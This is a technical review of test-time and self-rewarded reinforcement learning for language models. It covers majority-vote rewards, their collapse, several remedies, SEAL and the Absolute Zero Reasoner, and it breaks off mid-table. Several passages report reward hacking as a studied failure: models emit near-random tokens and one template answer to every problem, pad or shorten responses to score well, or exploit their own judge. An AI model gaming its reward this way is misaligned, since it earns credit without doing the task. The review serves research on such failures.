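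Wang and colleagues tracked individual AMC problems during majority-vote training. Their model learned to solve most of the problems its first vote had got right, and occasionally one the vote had missed. On AIME 2024, the gain over the vote also looks small. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first votes were right on 37% of the questions, and training raised its average accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%. Most of that rise could have come from sharpening.

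Zuo and colleagues also compared their method with reinforcement learning on the real MATH-500 answers, which would normally count as cheating. The two accuracy curves for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were close. By the end the model solved more than 80% of the problems, so the vote must have matched the answer key on most of them.

### The "lucky hit" explanation

On AIME 2024, training worked even though only 37% of the first pseudo-labels were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain this by distinguishing label accuracy from reward accuracy. Label accuracy is the share of questions whose pseudo-label is correct. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the pseudo-label as they would from the true answer, and it started at 92%. A wrong rollout should get a reward of 0, and it still gets 0 from a wrong pseudo-label as long as the two answers differ. The researchers call this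 a "lucky hit". Lucky hits were frequent because the model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total.

An example shows what the 92% figure leaves out. Suppose the true answer is 7 and eight rollouts give the answers below. The most common answer is 5, so 5 becomes the pseudo-label.

| Answer | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
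| Reward from the vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward from the true answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the eight rewards are correct, and all five are zeros. Both positive rewards go to the wrong answer, 5, while the only correct rollout, 7, gets zero. Under GRPO, each 5 gets a positive advantage, and the 7 gets the same negative advantage as wrong answers like 2 and 4. The update therefore makes 5 more likely and 7 less likely, the reverse of what rewards based on the true answer would have done. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of majority voting, which discards every rollout outside the majority, including the correct ones.

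High reward accuracy is also easy to get with a weak model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was wrong in about 87% of its attempts at AIME 2024, so a program that gave every rollout a reward of 0 would have a reward accuracy of about 87% and teach the model nothing. This also explains why rewards can be more accurate when the model is weaker, which Zuo and colleagues call counterintuitive. A weaker model produces more wrong answers, so 0 is the correct reward more often.

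A wrong pseudo-label can still do harm when the answers are scattered. In Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning, an answer that won with few votes contributed little training text. GRPO largely removes that protection, because it gives each rewarded rollout a larger advantage when rewarded rollouts are rarer. If a share p of N rollouts matches the pseudo-label, their advantages add up to N√(p(1 − p)), so an answer with 17% of the vote gets as much total weight as one with 83%.

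Lucky hits occur, but they don't explain how the model learns correct answers. The 37% of pseudo-labels that are correct and the transfer between questions are more plausible explanations. In an experiment that supports this view, He and colleagues used majority-vote rewards to train the model on 32 problems where its majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the vote. After 100 steps, all the pseudo-labels were still wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish with a clean answer.

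A bigger vote does not fix a wrong majority either. Wang and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. A vote of 5 rollouts is right about 32% of the time, a vote of 25 about 15%, and a vote of 65 about 5%. If the model is right 60% of the time, the same votes are right about 68%, 85% and 95% of the time. More rollouts make the vote settle more reliably on the answer the model already favors. Nobody can tell from the rollouts alone whether that answer is right.

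### Solved examples as the anchor

Some test questions come with solved examples, which can correct a model even when all its rollouts agree on a wrong answer. The visual puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) include such examples. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a model on each puzzle's pairs just before it answered that puzzle.

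A handful of pairs is very little training data, so the researchers made more from them. They hid each pair's output in turn and had the model predict it from the other pairs. They also flipped and rotated the grids, swapped colours and changed the order of the pairs, which produced up to 250 training examples per puzzle. Training changed only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, and each puzzle got its own adapter.

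With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles, accuracy on the public evaluation set rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. With a model from another team, BARC, it reached 53.0%. Part of the gain came from having the model solve several flipped or rotated versions of each puzzle and vote on the final answer. The vote was not used in training. In tests with a smaller model, leaving the flips, rotations and colour swaps out of training cut the number of solved puzzles by 55%. The public puzzles had been online for years, so the base models may have seen some of them before. Still, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC competition, describes test-time training as a dominant approach among entries based on language models.

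The external check here is the output grids, which the puzzle's designer made. If the model has settled on the wrong rule, it will usually mispredict a hidden grid, and training will push it away from that rule. A majority vote needs only the question, but this method also needs solved examples that follow the same rule, which an AIME problem doesn't include. It can also fail if the model finds a rule that fits all the examples but is not the intended one.

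The approach also works beyond grids. Akyürek and colleagues gave a Llama 3.1 model ten solved examples for each task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy was 50.5% with the examples in its prompt and 57.8% when it was also trained on them. Results varied by task, and accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

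### Measuring the model after an update

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which uses a more direct external check. The model reads a new passage or puzzle and writes a "self-edit", which consists of training text, settings for the training run, or both. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit and gives the copy a test with known answers. Following ReST-EM, it then fine-tunes the original model to write self-edits like those that raised the score. The researchers first tried GRPO and PPO but found them unstable here. A follow-up study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, and that SEAL covers only a narrow version of this.

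In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn facts from short passages and then answer questions about them without seeing the text. Its accuracy was 32.7% with no training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding a list of implications that the model drew from the passage raised accuracy to 39.7%. After two rounds of SEAL, the model wrote better lists, and training with them raised accuracy to 47.0%. Lists written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%.

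In the other experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose the settings for Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training, including the flips and rotations and the learning rate. After SEAL training, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. The evaluation used only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

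SEAL bases its reward on a measured result, so a self-edit gets no credit for being confident or resembling the model's other self-edits. Every passage or puzzle used to train the self-edit writer therefore needs a matching test with known answers, although the trained model can write self-edits for new passages without one. Each reward also requires fine-tuning and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, whereas a vote only requires counting answers. At that rate, one round with 50 passages and five self-edits each would take two to three hours if run one at a time. The updates also interfere with each other, and when the researchers applied a series of self-edits to the same model, it gradually forgot the earlier passages.

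Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the test questions itself while it can still see the passage, so that SEAL could learn from text that comes without questions. The passage would still limit what counts as a correct answer, but the model would choose the questions and the expected answers. If it got something in the passage wrong, the same mistake could end up in both the training text and the test.

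## 2025 to 2026: why majority-vote training rises and then collapses

Zuo and colleagues applied majority-vote rewards to small sets of test questions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used almost the same reward for general training and called the method Self-Rewarded Training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to match the majority answer from 32 rollouts per problem and, for comparison, a second copy to match the real answers. They then tested both copies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which they had kept out of the training data.

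On two training sets, 12,000 problems from MATH and 919 from past AIME competitions, training with majority votes reached about the same peak accuracy as training with the answer key. On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems mostly from a training site for mathematics competitions, the voting copy at first improved as fast as the copy trained with the answer key. Its accuracy peaked at around 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the other copy kept slowly improving. At its peak, the voting copy was about twice as accurate as the original model and had reached 75% of the other copy's final accuracy. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in a decline.

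As accuracy fell on DAPO, the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found essentially random tokens followed by a template answer that was nearly the same for every problem.

### Why one answer to every problem earns the full reward

The template answer is an optimal solution to the task that the reward sets. Let p(a | x) be the probability that the model gives answer a to problem x. With many rollouts, the average reward on x is the share of the most common answer, so training maximises

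J = average over problems of maxₐ p(a | x).

The highest possible value is 1, and the model reaches it by always giving the same answer to the same problem. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a model that answers "0" to every problem scores the same as one that solves them all. When the problems are hard, answering "0" is much easier to learn than solving them, which is consistent with training collapsing earlier on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems. A KL penalty discourages such a large change, but Shafayat and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001.

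### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues worked out what repeated voting does to a single problem. They start from the usual objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here π(y) is the new model's probability of writing rollout y, π₀(y) is the reference model's, and r(y) is the reward. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to one, gives

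π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Under a vote, r is 1 for rollouts that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. A full update, meaning one that reaches the optimum, therefore multiplies the majority rollouts by e^(1/β) before rescaling everything to total one. If p is the majority answer's share, then

new p = p · e^(1/β) ÷ (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This is the selection rule with e^(1/β) and 1 in place of the pass rates. When β = 1, the factor e^(1/β) is 2.718. If the majority answer starts with a share of 0.40, four full updates raise its share to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and then 0.97, whether or not the answer is right. If the correct answer is a different one that starts at 0.35, the same four updates cut its share to less than 0.02.

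These figures assume that each new model becomes the reference for the next update. If the original model stayed the reference throughout, the share would stop rising at 0.64. In practice this limit has little effect, because with β at 0.001 the stopping point is indistinguishable from 1.

He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and its share rises at every step, the share approaches 1 geometrically, with the remainder multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step. In the limit, the model keeps only the original rollouts that lead to the majority answer, in their original proportions.

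The second assumption is too weak for that conclusion. A share that goes 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on rises at every step but never passes 0.50. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the full update. The share does then approach 1. If every update covers exactly that fraction, each one eventually multiplies the remaining gap by about 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). Only full updates give the stated rate, which is 0.37 in the example, and they approach it gradually, with successive factors of 0.59, 0.47, 0.41 and 0.38. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the factor is about 0.94.

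The direction held up when He et al. tested it directly by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. Each leading answer kept its lead, growing from between 7% and 15% of the rollouts to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps.

### Five rewards and their failures

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the whole DAPO set. Training on majority votes again matched or beat training on the answer key at first, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

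They also compared voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence. All five are intrinsic rewards, computed from the model's own outputs.

| Reward | What scores highly | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the response as a whole | Very short responses |
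| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer responses generally score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens scores 0.35 and one of a hundred scores 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this bias toward short responses but creates another, because a model can raise its average by padding the response with predictable repetition. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so neither shortening nor padding a response directly raises its reward.

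The starting model also affects how long training lasts before it collapses. Like Zuo et al., He et al. tracked reward accuracy, which approaches zero when all the rollouts agree on wrong answers, because each then earns a reward of 1 when it should earn 0. Reward accuracy was near zero by step 200 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama 3.1 8B. It stayed above 80% for another 1.5B Qwen model that had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

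He et al. propose using the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from training with an answer key. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training. The training needs no correct answers, but calculating reward accuracy as they define it requires them, even though they describe the test as needing none.

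### Small sets, and how training beats the first vote

Zuo et al.'s long runs on test questions mostly avoided collapse, and the main reason seems to be that they used few problems. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model saw a 32-problem set 600 times but a 16,384-problem set only about once. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repeats, the 32-problem sets never collapsed and the 512-problem sets always did. The larger sets also moved the model further from its starting point, with a KL divergence about twice as high for 512 problems as for 32.

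Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They attribute this to the small size of the set: the rollouts for each question soon agree, so every advantage becomes zero and the updates stop. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still disagree. The model then earns more reward from a habit that produces agreement on problems it has not yet seen, such as giving a template answer, than from settling each problem separately.

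Majority-vote training can fail even on a small set of questions. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, its rollouts came to agree almost completely while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. Accuracy fell most steeply on their largest set, 1,351 mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where Llama 3.2 3B collapsed after starting at 43.5%. Two models that started above 55% improved on the same questions.

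The gains that Zuo and colleagues found beyond the accuracy of the first vote don't contradict the sharpening theorem, because the theorem covers one problem in isolation and assumes that its majority answer never changes. When a model trains on a set of problems, training on the others can change that answer.

Experiments by He and colleagues fit this account. Training on a single problem rarely changed whether the model answered it correctly. Across 25 runs, the answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. The outcome depended largely on whether the highest-scoring rollouts were usually correct. Yet training on mostly wrong labels improved accuracy on other problems.

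Transfer between problems can therefore explain both the rise and the collapse. Early on, training spreads habits that help on many problems, such as finishing with a clean answer. Later it can spread the habit of ignoring the question. The reward reinforces both kinds of habit because both increase agreement.

### Random and wrong rewards

The early rise is hard to interpret because some models improve even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500 in percentage points.

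| Reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |

Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to something the model already did. Before training, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. Those responses were correct more often than the others. After training, the share exceeded 90%. They attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is looser for tokens that are already likely, so on average it reinforces the model's existing behaviour. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain. Llama and OLMo models, which do not reason in code this way, mostly gained little or nothing from such rewards.

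These controls make gains on Qwen models weaker evidence for voting than they appear. Training on the vote gained 27 points, less than 6 more than training on random rewards. Shafayat and colleagues used the same Qwen model for all their experiments, so their finding that voting kept pace with the answer key does not show that the votes supplied the same information. Wang and colleagues also mention that models may have memorised test problems that leaked into their training data. Zuo and colleagues' gains on Llama models are harder to dismiss, though some of those may also come from better-finished answers.

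### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

A vote can fail in two ways. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or the most likely answer may be right but lose in a particular sample. Wang and colleagues separate the two for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled vote picks the less likely answer. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

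U = B + (1 − 2B) · V.

If the most likely answer is right, U equals V, and V shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. If the most likely answer is wrong, U equals 1 − V. The label is then correct only when the majority vote happens to pick a different answer, which becomes rarer with more rollouts.

Wang and colleagues compared majority votes over 16, 32 and 64 rollouts on AMC. Using more rollouts made the pseudo-labels and accuracy steadier during training, as expected if larger votes reduce sampling error.

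During training, sampling error can turn into a wrong majority. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 55% of the time. A majority vote over 33 rollouts picks the correct answer about 28% of the time, so at first training rewards both answers, but it rewards the wrong one more often. If those updates lower the correct answer's share to 30%, it wins less than 1% of votes, and almost every later update reinforces the wrong answer.

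Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in real runs in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They tracked the MATH-500 problems that Llama 3.2 3B ended up getting wrong or solving less often. Early in training, the correct answer won the vote on these problems in about 58% of steps. By the final third it almost never won, and problems that had deteriorated rarely recovered. They also measured the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate rose while answers were competing and collapsed once one dominated, before overall accuracy visibly fell. It can therefore serve as a warning, and unlike accuracy, it can be measured without an answer key.

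It is less clear how much damage this does. Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems as "degraded" in the Llama run and only 0.2% as "learned", but their criteria for "learned" are stricter. A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and drops by over 20 points, but as learned only if its accuracy rises from below 15% to at least 50%. A problem that goes from 30% to 100% counts as "marginal stable".

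The breakdown also conflicts with their main result. They report that degraded problems lost 63 points on average, which would leave accuracy on the whole set at about a third at most, but they also report that it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Their tracking is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the loss. With Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, they classify only 0.8% of problems as degraded.

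### Stopping early, freezing the labels and using easier problems

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with their correct answers. Accuracy on this set peaked at nearly the same step as on the other tests, so its peak was a good stopping point. This restores a limited external check, since the correct answers are used only to choose when to stop and the votes still supply every reward. Stopping early preserves the gains already made but doesn't produce further ones.

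They also took all the pseudo-labels from the original model before training, which made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to training on fresh votes. Frozen labels remove the incentive for a template answer, because "0" earns a reward only on problems whose label is 0.

Frozen labels do not protect against every kind of overtraining. He et al. ran a harsher test by freezing the rollouts as well as the labels. They took one batch of 1,024 problems, with eight rollouts each, and made 1,024 updates using rewards from the first vote. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero.

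Shafayat and colleagues' third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose the problems either by the original model's accuracy or by how strongly its rollouts agreed, which requires no answer key. Both selections considerably delayed the collapse. The model kept improving over three passes and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on all of DAPO with the answer key. On average, the vote is more reliable on problems where the rollouts agree strongly, though they can still agree on a wrong answer. However, the model gets no practice on the hardest problems.

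### Weighing votes by their reliability

Other remedies keep training on hard problems but give weak votes less influence. Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO with a variant of DPO that makes smaller updates when the rollouts are divided. Their method also stores the rollouts for a question when they all agree, and trains on them again if a later vote contradicts them.

The gains were largest where ordinary voting had failed. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the model that fell to 10.9% under ordinary voting reached 45.3%, and Llama 3.2 3B reached 45.8% instead of collapsing. The training algorithm also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weighing the votes. Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 settings, including two on AIME 2025 where every method collapsed. The models in those two settings started below 1%, and smaller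 updates cannot supply a correct answer that the model hardly ever produces.

Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate to decide when to intervene. While a problem's majority answer keeps changing, it reduces that answer's reward and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If one answer then comes to dominate, it skips most further updates on that problem. Compared with ordinary voting, TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The method gives correct minority answers more time to gain votes, but it also rewards wrong ones that have enough votes.

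Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, go further and sometimes give no answer a positive label. They do this because GRPO's scaling reinforces each rollout that gave the top answer more strongly when that answer has a smaller share of the votes. Their method, SCRL, gives the top answer a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points.

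SCRL can still learn from such a question through negative labels. It penalises answers that get less than 12.5% of the votes and come from rollouts in which the model was at least as uncertain as average. When answers are scattered, most rare ones are wrong, so it is easier to identify answers to avoid than one to imitate. The uncertainty condition protects some rare answers that may be right, but SCRL can still penalise a correct answer if the model was unsure of it.

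With 32 rollouts per vote, Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 26.9%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary voting. Its average advantage across five benchmarks was 7.7 points, but most of that came from Minerva, a set of technical problems. SCRL reached 41.6% on Minerva, while voting peaked at 14.5% and then deteriorated. Without Minerva, the average advantage was 2.8 points. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL did worse than voting on Minerva, scoring 29.5% against 31.6%.

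All these methods evaluate a vote from the distribution of the model's own rollouts, so they cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. For example, a wrong answer with 60% of the votes easily passes SCRL's test.

### Checking votes with a program

Catching such mistakes takes evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) gets that evidence by running code. A second language model, the verifier, turns the calculations in each rollout into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout's vote counts five times in the main setting. Four rollouts that pass can therefore outvote twelve that do not, by 20 votes to 12. Training then rewards rollouts that agree with the winning answer, as before.

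The method beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, though several differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8%, compared with 15.8% under ordinary voting. When the same model acted as its own verifier, it reached 16.7%. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, self-checking worked almost as well as the separate verifier. With 16 rollouts per question instead of 64, the method reached 20.0% on AIME 2024 and used 60% fewer tokens than ordinary voting with 64 rollouts.

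The interpreter is reliable, but translating a rollout's reasoning into code can introduce errors. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the verifier's verdicts were right about 73% of the time. Because of these errors, giving extra weight to rollouts that passed the check worked better than discarding all those that failed, and a very weak verifier made the labels less stable than a plain majority vote did. A program built from a rollout's own reasoning can also repeat a misreading of the question, so the check may catch a multiplication error but still confirm the answer to the wrong equation.

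Tool checks helped most on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The verifier translated each solution into logical constraints, and a solver program tested whether all the constraints could be true together. Before this training, the model solved 52.1% of the puzzles. Training with ordinary majority votes lowered this to 48.6%, while training with Liao and colleagues' tool-checked votes raised it to 78.5%.

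The tool's place in the training loop also matters. When the researchers let the model being trained call the interpreter during its rollouts and kept the plain vote, results got worse. They suggest that mistakes in using the tool mixed with mistakes in reasoning, and that the vote reinforced both.

He and colleagues tested a check that uses no tool on Countdown, a puzzle whose goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model judged its own solutions, and its verdicts served as training rewards. Finding an expression is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own judge. They then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. The researchers class this reward as external. The rules of arithmetic determine the correct verdict, but the model still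 has to produce it, and the base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

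## 2025: code interpreters and the Absolute Zero Reasoner

Liao and colleagues' verifier had to translate each solution into a program before Python could check it, and the translation introduced errors. A problem that is already a program doesn't need translating. In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues used this idea to build a self-play method called the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR). One language model writes short Python programs, turns them into reasoning problems and solves those problems. The Python interpreter runs the programs to produce the correct answers.

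### Three tasks from one program

Each problem combines a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. One part is missing, and the solver has to work it out. Zhao and colleagues call this deduction when the missing part is the output, abduction when it is the input, and induction when it is the program.

As proposer, the model might write the program f(x) = max(x) − min(x), which returns the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in a list, with a sample input such as [3, 8, 5]. Python, not the model, then computes the output, 5, so the reference answer is correct even if the model misunderstands its own program.

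In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input [3, 8, 5] and must predict the output, 5. In abduction, it gets the program and the output 5 and must find an input that produces it. Several inputs work, so Python runs the program on the solver's answer, and any input that makes the program return 5, such as [0, 5], counts as correct.

Induction needs more examples, because countless programs turn [3, 8, 5] into 5. The proposer takes an existing program and writes ten new inputs for it, plus a short message describing the function. Python computes the ten outputs. The solver gets the message and five of the input–output pairs, and must write a program that also fits the other five. Suppose it writes max(x) − x[0], the largest number minus the first. That works for any list that starts with its smallest number, like [3, 8, 5], but for [8, 3, 5] it returns 0 instead of 5. One such list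 among the hidden pairs would expose the mistake. A program that sorts the list and subtracts the first number from the last would pass, even though its code differs from the original.

### Validation and the buffers

A new problem has to pass three checks before training uses it:

1. Python runs the program on the input. The run must finish without an error and return something.
2. A filter rejects any program that uses a listed module or function. The list includes `random`, `datetime` and `subprocess`.
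3. Python runs the program a second time, and the two outputs must match.

Zhao and colleagues present the list as a safety measure, but it probably also keeps out some practically unsolvable problems. It bans `hashlib` and `bcrypt`, which scramble data in ways that are practically impossible to reverse, so a model couldn't work out the answer to an abduction task based on them. The third check uses only two runs, to save computing time. It is weak by itself, since a program that returns one of two values at random passes half the time. For induction, all ten inputs must pass.

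These checks are AZR's gate, and they ignore difficulty. A valid problem enters training even if the model always solves it or never does.

Valid problems go into three buffers, one for each type of task. To fill them before training, the researchers gave the model a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and had it write a few hundred more. During training, the prompt for a new deduction or abduction problem contains six past examples and asks for a problem that differs from them. Induction problems take their programs from the deduction and abduction buffers. When the model writes too few valid new problems, old ones make up the difference. The researchers draw from the buffers uniformly for simplicity. When they tried favouring recent programs, they saw signs of a possible collapse.

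### Rewards for proposing and solving

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a formatting error. For the proposer, the model attempts each new problem eight times, and the reward depends on the share s of attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

| Successes out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
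|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

This reward is highest when the model's success rate on a problem is one in eight, the lowest rate above zero. A problem that the model solves half the time earns little more than half as much, although Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty.

Chance softens this preference. If the model's true probability of solving a problem is q, the proposer's average reward is

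(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸.

The first term is the average of 1 − s. The second removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail, which would otherwise earn a reward of 1. The result is largest when q is about 26%. A problem with a true success rate of one in eight earns less on average, because all eight attempts fail about a third of the time. The best success rate for the proposer also depends on the number of attempts, and with 64 per problem it would be about 6%. *CompassPlay* (2026) lists 1 − s as a common difficulty reward in self-play and proposes a replacement.

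The problems got harder during training. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) collected 800 deduction problems from different stages of an AZR run and had two models attempt each one eight times. Later problems had lower success rates and drew longer responses. When the researchers changed the reward to peak at a 50% success rate, final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

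GRPO compares the rewards of several rollouts for the same problem, but AZR trains on one rollout per prompt. It sorts rollouts into six groups by role and task type, then applies GRPO's advantage formula within each group.

Suppose the model solves 70% of its deduction problems and 30% of its induction problems. With separate baselines, a correct deduction answer gets an advantage of about 0.65 and a correct induction answer about 1.53. A shared baseline would give both an advantage of 1, and deduction answers would become more likely overall simply because deduction is easier. Unlike GRPO's baseline, AZR's still gives a positive advantage to a correct answer on a problem that the model always solves.

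AZR used no KL penalty, but its model isn't rewarded for collapsing to a single answer, as models trained on majority votes can be. A solver that answers "0" to everything is right only when the program returns 0. The same model also proposes the problems and could write programs that return 0, but the proposer earns nothing for a problem that every attempt solves. Zhao and colleagues describe the roles as mildly adversarial, since one usually earns less when the other earns more.

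Rising rewards don't prove the problems are getting better. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports nine rounds of self-play on the same three types of task. Rewards rose gradually, but a measure of the amount of learnable structure in the generated tasks was unstable.

### Results on mathematics and programming

Zhao and colleagues tested AZR on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which it had trained on. The overall score is the mean of the programming average and the mathematics average. The figures for the general-purpose 14B model are averages of its published benchmark scores.

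| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 | 8.0 |
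| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7B coder model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-collected problems. It led by 0.3 points in programming, but three models trained on collected mathematics problems did better in mathematics, averaging 41.6 to 45.8. AZR raised Llama's overall score by less than the 4.5 points gained from training on 8,500 collected mathematics problems.

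Small differences in these scores mean little because each model attempted each question once, and the two AIME competitions have only 30 questions each. One more correct AIME answer raises the overall score by almost 0.3 points.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more. Results for the three coder models support this, but the 14B model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B model, so it had more room to improve. Among the general-purpose models, the gain rose only from 7.0 points at 7B to 8.0 points at 14B.

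The most surprising result is how much practice on small programs improved mathematics. The researchers compare the 7B coder model's 15.2-point gain with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on collected programming problems. However, four of those six started from versions that already followed instructions and scored well in mathematics. The two that started from the same coder model as AZR gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than AZR.

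Part of the improvement probably comes from abilities that ordinary training also brings out. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers trained on about a million examples and 150,000 reinforcement learning pairs, scored 46.7 overall. AZR brought the corresponding base model to about the same score, 46.8, without using that data.

Zhao and colleagues also did not include a run with random rewards. Shao and colleagues had found that random rewards alone could raise a Qwen2.5 model's mathematics score by more than 20 points, so readers cannot tell from the Qwen results how much the Python checks contributed. The smaller gain on Llama is harder to explain by this effect.

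### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers removed parts of AZR one at a time from the run on the general-purpose 7B model to find out what each added.

| Version | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
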